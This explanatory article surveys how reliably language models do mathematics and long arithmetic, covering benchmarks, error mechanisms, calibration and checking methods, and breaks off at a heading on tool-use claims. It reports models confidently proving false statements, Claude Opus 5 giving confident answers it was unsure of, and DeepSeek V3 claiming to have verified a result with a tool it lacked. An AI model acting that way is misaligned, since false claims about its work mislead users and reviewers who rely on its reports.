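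The remaining failures would worry an engineer. On the isolated track, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible. With web access, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question.

### Proofs of false statements

Olympiad proof problems use true statements, but in ordinary use people sometimes ask a model to confirm something false. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test measures how models respond to such requests.

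Each test question takes a result from a recent paper and alters it into a plausible statement that contradicts the original, for example by reversing the direction of an implication. The model has no tools and is told to "Try to prove the following statement". It gets two points if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it, and none if it claims a proof. If it changes the statement without saying so and proves the new version, it gets one point, or none if the new version still contradicts the paper. Another model grades the answers, which is fairly easy because any proof of the altered statement must be wrong.

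| Model | USA olympiad 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 at the olympiad but scored only about half as high on false statements, so a model that can prove difficult statements will evidently still sometimes offer proofs of false ones.

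The instruction is a little unfair, since it asks for a proof and penalises models for trying to supply one. MathArena therefore ran another version that gave three models both the true and the false form of 56 statements and asked them to decide whether each was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on this version, but it still judged only 60.7% of the false statements correctly, compared with 81.3% of the true ones. The weakest of the three, Step 3.5 Flash, got 46.7% overall, slightly worse than chance.

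Asking models to check their work helped some of them. After up to two rounds of criticism and revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the original task rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1's rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models mostly tried to repair their faulty proofs when they should have rejected the statement.

Another weakness of BrokenArXiv is that every statement in it is false, so a useless model that refused to prove anything would get full marks. *Euston* (2026), a project to train models not to "prove" false statements, adds a test with 200 true and 200 false statements, on which a model that always refuses scores 50%. MathArena also acknowledges that BrokenArXiv measures how models respond to flawed requests, and only indirectly how reliable they are in research. It argues that such requests are common, especially from people using models on questions they don't fully understand.

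Human graders have seen the same behaviour in university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a problem that asks for a proof of a partly false theorem about connecting all the points in a network with the lowest total edge weight. One expert wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof contained "made up facts". GPT-5 Pro identified the theorem as false, but then proved a different false claim. On an algebra problem with the same kind of flaw, OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute the statement but still declared it correct.

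The engineering equivalent would be asking a model to show that a beam can carry a load that it can't. A model that accepts the claim may work backwards from it, perhaps by choosing a generous formula or leaving out a load. A program that calculates the beam's strength gives the same figure whatever answer the user wants, although someone still has to choose its inputs.

BrokenArXiv's published results stop at GPT-5.5, and later models may resist false claims better. Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score at the 2026 IMO, but while testing it, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

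### What an average says about one calculation

A test score is an average over the questions in the test. An engineer with one beam to design needs to know how likely the model is to be right about that beam, and the average can be a poor guide.

Most of these tests are too small to show that failures are rare. A model that fails 12% of problems, independently of one another, still has about a 5% chance of getting 24 in a row right. Anthropic's 24 correct solutions are even weaker evidence because they covered only six different problems.

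Based on the reactor study's figures, one person doing simple arithmetic and another checking it independently would leave about 3 undetected errors in 1,000 calculations. By the same reasoning, a model would need to get about 1,000 calculations in a row right to show with similar confidence that it was at least that reliable. The model may well fail less often on a simple beam than on an olympiad problem, but olympiad results don't show how much less often.

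High test scores don't guarantee correct answers to easy questions, because models can also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. MathArena found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes got fairly easy problems wrong while doing well on harder ones. The phrase "think step by step" in the instructions made the model stop working too soon. Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly on one set of problems until the testers turned on an outdated setting that was no longer recommended. MathArena noticed the first fault because the model scored well below Google's own figure, and found the second after feedback from other testers. Someone asking a single question would probably just get the worse answer.

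A high score sometimes comes from a larger system than the one a person is using. Scientific American describes a test on research problems in which the best entry solved six or seven out of ten. That entry was built around a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. A basic model by itself tends to evade such a problem or invent an answer. Some of the systems cost almost $1,000 to run.

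The same system can perform differently from one attempt to the next. Anthropic replaced one of Claude Opus 5's olympiad attempts because it ran out of space after 256,000 tokens. In Chandra and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access but gave no valid answer with it, because it kept hitting its output limit. They ran each version only once, so they could not tell how often this would happen.

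In linked calculations, one mistake can ruin several answers. Chandra and colleagues included a group of connected problems about the behaviour of electrons in materials. With web access, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in that group, and it spread through the rest. This was the main reason the model solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without. Engineering calculations are often linked in the same way. For example, the load on a floor determines the size of the beam, and the beam's weight adds to the load on the column.

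A test also gives every question the same weight, even though some errors matter more than others. GPT-6 Astra's only failure in the main version was a puzzle whose solution involved a play on words, which probably wouldn't matter to an engineer. The analysis of Sleipner A covered several thousand places on the structure, and its average accuracy might have looked excellent, but the platform sank because the analysis was wrong at the ends of a few walls.

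### Why proof and long arithmetic can come apart

An olympiad medal is weak evidence of skill at long calculations because the contest mostly leaves them out. Students have only pen and paper, so the problems must be solvable with a good idea and without too much arithmetic.

Longer numbers also make a calculation longer, but not necessarily a proof. Multiplying two numbers by the school method means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. Two four-digit numbers need 16 of these small products, and two 20-digit numbers need 400, plus all the additions. A model that made a mistake in one small product in 1,000 would get all 400 right only 67% of the time. But the proof that the product of two even numbers is divisible by 4 is one line long, however many digits the numbers have. The same model might even write an excellent two-page proof, because most of the difficulty there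 is in finding the argument.

Small slips also do more damage in some tasks than in others. A proof with a wrong sign in one line may still have the right structure, and an olympiad grader can take off a point and accept the rest. A product with one wrong digit is wrong, and if that digit is near the front, the answer may be too far off to use.

Training may widen the gap between models' skill at mathematical reasoning and their skill at long arithmetic. Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind trained its 2025 olympiad model on additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data. A company whose model can call a calculator has less reason to spend money training it to multiply 20-digit numbers.

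The two skills overlap. On the two geometry problems in the 2026 USA olympiad, many models avoided the usual geometric arguments and wrote pages of algebra, so they can carry out a long symbolic calculation in text. These pages were the hardest to check. MathArena's human reviewers assumed that the AI graders had found all the important flaws in them, and concentrated on marking those flaws consistently.

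Models released around the same time as these olympiad successes still often got calculations wrong when Kreitner and colleagues told them to answer without a calculator or written steps.

Most engineering calculations fall between a short proof and a 20-digit product. The calculation for Stewart's concrete beam took 11 steps with fairly short numbers, and a current reasoning model could plausibly do it in text. The analysis of Sleipner A divided the platform into 23,000 elements, and solving the equations for them would take at least millions of multiplications. With the 256,000 tokens it had for each olympiad problem, Claude Opus 5 would run out of space long before finishing, even if it made no mistakes.

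## How often unaided calculation goes wrong, and why

Unaided arithmetic is easier to measure than most of what models do, because a program can generate any number of long sums and mark the answers exactly. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), all at Google, started *AI-rithmetic* with the simplest case, adding two whole numbers. They generated 100 random sums of two equally long numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They sent all 10,000 sums to each model with the question "What is A + B?" and an instruction to write just the answer.

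The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download. The marking was generous. It ignored commas and counted a reply with several numbers as correct if any of them was right.

Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and some sums went wrong with only two or three digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

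Bie and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a code interpreter. The model usually added the numbers with a short Python script and did far better. The remaining errors occurred when it either did not use the interpreter or copied the result wrongly.

Bie and colleagues asked the models for a direct answer, but some may have reasoned first. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models can reason in text hidden from the user, and the paper does not report how much they did. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B are not reasoning models, so their scores are the clearest measure of direct answers. All of these models are more than a year old, and their scores are more out of date than the reasons for their mistakes.

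### Misplaced digits and wrong carries

Two faults account for more than half of every model's errors. In the first, which Bie and colleagues call misalignment, the model lines up the two numbers wrongly and treats one of them as ten or a thousand times its real size. The second is a wrong carry. Wrong carries cluster in columns that add up to 9, which is just too small to carry, or to 10, which is just big enough.

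| Sum | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 23 | 59 | 69 | The units add up to 9, but the model carries 1 anyway |
| 36 + 24 | 60 | 50 | The units add up to 10, but the model does not carry |
| 52 + 31 | 83 | 551 | The model adds 520 and 31 |
| 555,555 + 123,456 | 679,011 | 555,678,456 | The model adds 555,555,000 and 123,456 |

In the test, an answer counted as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched the sum of the shifted numbers. A random answer would do so about once in 50,000 times.

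Two faults, carrying wrongly and misaligning digits, account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly carried wrongly, while the other two mostly misaligned digits. Misalignment makes almost the whole answer wrong, whereas a wrong carry usually affects only a digit or so. Across all the models, almost 18,000 answers had one of these faults. That is at least a quarter of all answers, though half of the sums had more than 50 digits, which hardly anyone needs to add.

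Carrying is awkward for a model that answers directly, because it writes from left to right and each digit can depend on a carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. Usually the next column is enough to determine the carry. If its digits add up to 8 or less, it can't produce a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it must. If they add up to exactly 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one from the column after it, which may in turn depend on the column after that. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, including the first one the model writes.

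Misalignment seems to depend partly on how the tokenizer splits up numbers, since the typical shift was the length of one full token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma, whose tokens hold one digit, usually shifted it by one.

GPT-5 also has three-digit tokens, and it was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits 123456789 into 123, 456 and 789, but it splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456,000 in the first number and only 4,560 in the second, so the model has to account for the length of the last token to get the place values of the others right. The models with one-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, though, and Bie and colleagues suggest that three-digit tokens may help when the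 digits divide evenly into threes.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that a sum contains n risky carries, meaning columns that add up to 9 or 10, and that the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. If it makes no other mistakes, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 15, the formula gives 86%. Bie and colleagues credit it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it to language models in 2023. The formula for students doing calculations with many steps has the same form.

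About one column in five is risky, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15 risky carries. The formula gives the following chances for other lengths.

| Digits in each number | Risky carries | Correct if p = 1% | Correct if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 75 | 15 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 13% | 82% |

Bie and colleagues tested the assumption of independence by taking sums with exactly 15 risky carries and counting how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance of i correct carries before the first mistake should be p(1 − p)ⁱ, where p is the chance of a mistake on each risky carry. Gemma 3 27B followed this pattern closely. Others fitted less well, and several were less likely to slip on the last risky carry than the formula predicts. This would make sense if the difficulty is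 looking ahead, because few digits remain to the right of the last risky carry.

The formula says nothing about misaligned numbers, where a single slip can ruin the whole answer.

### How a model adds

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. They have found methods that look very different from the one taught in school. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reviews several of these findings. One group showed in 2024 that models represent numbers partly as waves. A wave that repeats every ten units has the same height at 7, 17 and 27, so it can represent the last digit. A wave that repeats every two units separates odd numbers from even ones, and very long waves indicate rough size. Some parts of the models used the long waves to estimate the size of the answer, while others used the short ones to work out its digits.

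Other researchers have found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add two numbers by combining their positions on it. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read 347 as a single token. Another study, which Bie and colleagues cite, found that one addition triggers several independent, flawed mechanisms that together usually favour the right answer.

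These findings come mostly from small or older models and from sums that the models answered directly, so other models may add differently. They suggest that a direct answer comes from estimates that are usually good enough to pick the right digit, which would explain why errors cluster around 9 and 10.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives a formula for how a model computes a carry. In effect, the model divides the total of the next column to the right by 10, adds the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part of the result is the carry. For the tens digit of 36 + 23, the result is 0.9, so there is no carry. For 36 + 24, it is exactly 1.0, so there is a carry of 1. The model's internal version of this result is noisy, and if the noise pushes it across a whole number, the carry is wrong.

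If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the true value is a distance d from the boundary, the chance of crossing it is

Q(d/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that the noise is more than z standard deviations in one particular direction. Take σ = 0.05 as an example. A column that adds up to 9 gives 0.9, which is two standard deviations below 1, so the model carries wrongly about 2.3% of the time. A column that adds up to 7 gives 0.7, which is six standard deviations away, and the chance falls to about one in a billion. A value of exactly 1.0 is right on the boundary, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction loses the carry.

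The noise is in the model's internal calculation, separate from the random draw that chooses each token, so greedy decoding does not remove it.

### Why multiplication is harder

An approximate method has more chances to get a carry wrong in multiplication than in addition, because the carry can take many more values. When two numbers are added, each carry is either 0 or 1. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains two products of 9 × 9, plus 8 carried from the units. The total is 170, so the carry to the next column is 17.

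In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made models answer directly by switching off their reasoning and starting each reply with the word "Answer", so that the number had to come next. After seeing ten questions with their answers, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested whether models fail because they misread the numbers. It presented 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as sound. It measured the difficulty of each one by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4, or 16. Accuracy fell as this score rose and was often close to zero above 100, which is the score for two five-digit numbers without any zeros. The errors came from the calculation, since in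 separate checks the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even in formats where their multiplication was much worse.

Bolton and colleagues looked at what the wrong answers have in common. They gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models and limited each reply to ten tokens, which left no room for working. The noisy-carry formula did not fit the results for two-digit numbers, probably because each digit of a product depends on so many smaller results. But when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The model seems to have computed the digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, as a model that represents numbers partly as waves might. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models.

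When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. Its wrong answers usually had the right magnitude, so a rough estimate would have caught few of them.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied why models find multiplication so hard to learn in the first place. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models.) The product 1,256 × 1,478 = 1,856,368 shows the problem. The thousands digit, 6, comes from a column with four small products:

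6 × 1 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 8 = 48

Adding the 8 carried from the hundreds column makes 56, so the model writes 6 and carries 5. That 8 depends on the six small products further to the right, so the thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 in all. A model giving a direct answer must have all 10 available somewhere in its internal numbers.

Bai and colleagues trained very small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with the digits written in reverse, units first. A model trained in the standard way, on questions and answers, got fewer than 1% of products right. It quickly learned the two digits at the units end and the single digit at the other end, and later one more, but it never learned the four in the middle. Training had reached a point where the model got the easy digits right and no small adjustment improved the rest.

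Bai and colleagues also tried another training method. They first showed the model the full written working, then removed a little more of it at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. This model got 100% right without writing any working. They found that it calculated products of pairs of digits early on, stored them at the positions of earlier tokens, and retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. The model with standard training had not developed this kind of storage.

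Adding a second goal to the standard training, predicting the running total for each column, was also enough to teach the small transformer to multiply. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, accuracy rose from below 1% to 99%. So the model was capable of multiplying, but the usual training had failed to teach it how.

Bai and colleagues also write that making the model bigger does not help, because a version with 12 layers did no better than one with two. But they cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy, so a much larger model evidently can get most answers right.

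How people write numbers may be part of the difficulty. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication involves connections between distant digits only because a transformer reads numbers as a single line of text. If the products of individual digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. People do something similar on paper when they write partial products in columns and put each carry next to the digit it affects.

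*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) takes this further with a small Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters, which sees only three squares of a worksheet at a time and gives a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program lays out the sheet, writes down what the model gives and moves on to the next squares. Only 2,446 different views can occur, and the trained model handled all of them correctly. Mohsenvand proved in the proof assistant Lean that a model that passes this check will be right for numbers of any length, as long as the surrounding program is correct.

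This is a hybrid of a model and a tool, because the program tracks the model's place in the calculation. It shows that even a very small network can do exact arithmetic when it doesn't have to track its own place. Mohsenvand also proved that no limited set of tests can give such a guarantee when each step can depend on all the earlier ones, as it can when a model writes out its working.

### What written working costs

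The drawback of written working is its length. Kreitner and colleagues, in results first released in October 2025, tested eight leading models on nine kinds of task with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that used little or no reasoning did very well at addition. On multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, none of them got more than 60% of the available digits right, on average, before the first error, which is nine digits out of 15.

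Models that reasoned at length did much better on these tasks, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 small products, so even 5,000 tokens is more than 20 per product. Apple's researchers set a limit of 64,000 tokens for their puzzles, which would allow between two and 12 such calculations. With a code interpreter, a model needs only one line of code for each calculation. Kreitner and colleagues point out that using so many tokens makes long chains of calculation impractical, although later training may reduce the number needed.

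A model can still make arithmetic errors when it writes out its steps. In an informal test from May 2025, *are llms any good at mental math*, OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied 1,234,567 by 8,901,234. It correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later step was correct, but the dropped digit made the final answer 10,987,935,188,678, about 0.01% below the true product of 10,989,169,755,678.

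DeepSeek V3 also got the same product wrong, after several attempts that produced conflicting answers. It wrote that it had checked its incorrect result with a reliable computational tool, but it had no such tool.

A larger version of this test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), was updated in June 2026. Each model does seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 30, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

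It is unclear from the published results whether the models could reason at length or use tools, so a score of 35 may not measure unaided calculation. The score also covers only seven different products, one of which children learn in school.

The comparison with 2025 is flawed. In May 2025 no model appeared to get the nine-digit multiplication right, but the marking would have rejected a correct answer. The correct product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has 18 digits, and the expected answer was rounded because it was calculated in the programming language JavaScript, which normally keeps only about 16 digits exactly. The update fixed this, but nobody reran the older models.

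### Tests from late 2026

Mohsenvand's comparison of the Sketchpad system with ten language models on 31 October 2026 shows much more clearly what current models can do. It used 220 problems, 20 at each length, and Mohsenvand fixed the scoring rule in advance. The leading models ran through their companies' developer interfaces, with reasoning on a high setting and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Mohsenvand does not mention any tools.

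| Problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sums, 10 or 30 digits | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 sums, 100 digits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| 20 sums, 300 digits | 18 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 20 sums, 1,000 digits | 19 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 products, 2 to 10 digits | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 products, 15 digits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
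| 20 products, 20 digits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| All 220 | 217 | 216 | 207 | 199 | 149 |

The first three models got every product right, as well as every sum of up to 100 digits. By the school method, those 120 products take 15,620 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. If a model made an uncorrected mistake in one out of every 1,000 of these multiplications, it would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting all 20 of the longest products right. The models' real error rate must be far below 1 in 1,000, and far below the error rates for people doing arithmetic by hand.

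This is a large improvement over the models that Bie and colleagues tested, but some of it comes from the test conditions. Mohsenvand's models could write thousands of tokens of working, while Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer. Neither test measured how well the newest models add long numbers when they have to answer directly.

Accuracy on 1,000-digit sums is still roughly what the compounding formula predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 got 85% of them right. If wrong carries caused all the errors, it made slightly less than one mistake per 1,000 risky carries. However, the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. One wrong carry would rarely change hundreds of digits, so in some cases the model probably skipped or repeated part of a number.

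The models also failed in different ways. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures came from running out of tokens, as did most failures by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Users can see that something went wrong when no answer arrives. All seven mistakes by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers, well within the token limit and in the same form as the correct ones.

Hardly any engineer needs to add 300-digit numbers. For the lengths that come up in ordinary work, the three leading models made no mistakes in 540 answers, but that is too few to show that each model is as reliable as two people checking each other's work. The test also left out division, powers and standard deviations, which Kreitner and colleagues found were difficult for earlier models, and each question involved only one operation.

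In a longer chain of calculations, a model that checks each step can avoid some of the compounding. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out how much this helps. In their scheme, the model attempts a step, checks the result, and tries again if the check rejects it, up to R times. If the check rejects each attempt with a probability of at most ρ, and at most a share α of the results it accepts are wrong, the chance of getting all N steps right is at least

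[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

In one example, a calculation has 100 steps, with up to 12 attempts at each. A check rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 of the results it accepts is wrong. The chance of success is then more than 95%. If one accepted result in 100 were wrong, the guaranteed chance of success would be only about 36%. Extra attempts could not raise that guarantee above 37%, because retrying does not correct wrong results that the check has accepted.

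Liu and colleagues also gave open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of sums and products. Models with similar scores on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they eventually solved. For example, a model that always solves the same half of the problems gains nothing from more attempts, while one with a 50% chance of solving each problem will almost certainly solve every problem at least once. A user who asks the same question twice will therefore learn more from some models than from others.

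### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five chatbots on 500 everyday questions about matters such as savings, health, building work and physics. In October 2025, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 got between 45% and 63% of them right. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which runs a calculator website and has an obvious interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. Its calculators supplied the correct answers. The models are now out of date, and because the researchers used the ordinary chat websites, some answers may have involved tools.

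An answer was marked correct only if it matched the digits on Omni's display after rounding. One question was how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27, which Gemini and Grok gave. ChatGPT gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45, and all three were marked wrong.

None of those three answers is off by more than about 0.03%. A $16 difference would matter to a bank but not to someone planning their savings. Herambourg and colleagues attribute 35% of all the errors to rounding and 33% to calculation mistakes, so the overall scores mix answers that would be good enough for many purposes with ones that would not.

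## Whether a wrong answer can be noticed

An error does most harm when nobody notices it. If a model gets a share e of its calculations wrong, and its user catches a share d of those errors, the share of all answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

e × (1 − d)

A model that gets 5 answers in 100 wrong can be safer than one that gets 1 in 100 wrong, if its errors are easier to notice. If the user catches 19 out of every 20 of the first model's errors, 1 wrong answer in 400 remains. If the second model's errors go unnoticed, 1 in 100 remains.

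In Mohsenvand's test of long sums and products, Gemini 4 Argon failed more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but most of Gemini's failures were missing answers, which a user would notice. Each model gave four wrong answers that looked right.

### What a reviewer can inspect

With a direct answer, a reviewer has only the number, but can still test it quickly without redoing the calculation. One way is to estimate its rough size. Another is casting out nines, an old bookkeeper's check that replaces each number with the sum of its digits and repeats this until one digit is left. For 1,256 × 1,478, the digits of the first number add up to 14 and then 5, and those of the second to 20 and then 2. Multiplying 5 by 2 gives 10, which reduces to 1. The correct answer, 1,856,368, also reduces to 1, so it passes. The wrong answer 1,856,468 reduces to 2 and fails.

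Casting out nines works because 1, 10, 100 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. A single wrong carry changes the answer by one of those numbers, so the check always catches it. The check can't catch a misaligned sum, because treating 52 as 520 doesn't change the remainder. The wrong answer 551 for 52 + 31 passes, but a rough estimate would show that it is far too large. Together, the two checks would catch most of the misaligned sums and wrong carries that Bie and colleagues found. Casting out nines would also have caught the error in o3-mini's 14-digit product from 2025, which was too close to the right answer for a rough estimate to catch.

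Neither check helps much with word problems. If a model answers a question about a diode with "0.577 volts", the reviewer can't see which equation it used or what numbers it put in.

A reviewer can check written working line by line to find the first mistake. Researchers have found that a model's working is not always a true account of how it reached its answer, but this matters less for mathematics than for most subjects. If every line follows from the one before and the last line is the answer, the answer is right however the model arrived at it.

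This only works if the reviewer can see all the lines and has time to read them. The models that Kreitner and colleagues tested used thousands of tokens for a single hard calculation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the model's actual working. A summary may leave out the line with the mistake.

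A saved program is usually much shorter than written working, and a reviewer can run it again. The second run will repeat any mistake in the program, but it shows whether the reported number came from that program. A reviewer can also change the inputs. In the diode example, raising the source from 5 to 10 volts should raise the diode voltage only from about 0.696 to 0.716 volts, so if it doubles, something is wrong. Engineers similarly test simulation software on problems whose answers they already know.

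This works only if the program, its inputs and some record of its purpose survive. The Institution of Structural Engineers, a London-based professional body, warns in its guidance *Calculation models* that engineers often develop scripts in isolation and then forget them.

### How much a model's confidence is worth

A model could make its errors easier to find by giving a probability with each answer. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

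*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, especially in reasoning models, but confidence changed too little as questions got harder. Models without long reasoning gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Steps of 5% are too coarse for an engineer who needs to distinguish 1 error in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

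Models do worse when they have to give a range. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for rough estimates, with ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time. If a design relied on ten such ranges, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be about 1%, compared with 90% for properly calibrated ranges. Epstein and colleagues corrected the problem by adjusting the ranges statistically until 99% of them contained the true value. This method requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which an engineer with an unusual problem may not have.

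Models also seem to be more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented each option as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it presented each option as the user's. A user who wants a second opinion might therefore do better to start a new conversation and present the answer as their own, though the model will probably still be too confident.

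These tests provide little evidence about long calculations. In a long calculation, the later steps may show no sign of an earlier slip, such as o3-mini's dropped digit, and the model would then have no reason to lower its confidence.

Some software uses the probabilities a model gives its tokens as a hidden measure of confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. A high probability was a sign of a right answer when the model answered without long reasoning, but of a wrong answer when it used long reasoning. Anyone who uses this signal therefore has to test it on the model and mode they plan to use.

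### Asking the same question again

A user can also ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers call this self-consistency and often take the most common answer as the final one. If two answers to a calculation differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, how strongly that suggests they are correct depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes.

Suppose a model gets 10% of calculations wrong and is asked to do each one twice. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, and two wrong answers match half the time, only about 0.6% of the answers that agree will be wrong. But if the model always fails on the same tenth of the problems, and gives the same wrong answer both times, the figure stays at 10%.

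Althoubi measured how often wrong answers match. Two Qwen3 models answered 1,171 problems eight times each, with long reasoning and without it. If n of the eight answers to a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the same wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random will match is

C = the sum, over all wrong answers a, of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if three of five wrong answers share one value and the other two share another, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 0.4.

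Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five sets of problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Althoubi also looked only at problems that each model often got wrong in both modes. There were enough of these for nine comparisons, and wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all nine, so the increase was not just because the models failed on different problems when reasoning.

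But reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which a model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. In the formula at the start of this section, reasoning lowers e, but it also lowers d if the user's only check is to ask again.

Older models without long reasoning could be very consistent and still wrong. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 people on a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, that answer was wrong. Agreement was a better guide to correctness on contest mathematics problems, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. This is unsurprising, since two wrong answers are much more likely to match when there are only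 three to choose from.

Asking a different company's model is not a fully independent check either. In a smaller test, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

A model's arithmetic mistakes are probably sometimes random and sometimes systematic. A random slip in a long calculation could give almost any wrong number, so the same wrong answer is unlikely to recur. But a model that tends to shift one number by the length of a token when adding may well give the same wrong sum again. Asking a related question is therefore a better test than repeating the original. To check 1,256 × 1,478, a user can ask for 1,256 × 1,479 and subtract 1,256. Some of the digits and carries are different, but the result should still be 1,856,368.

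### Claims to have used a tool

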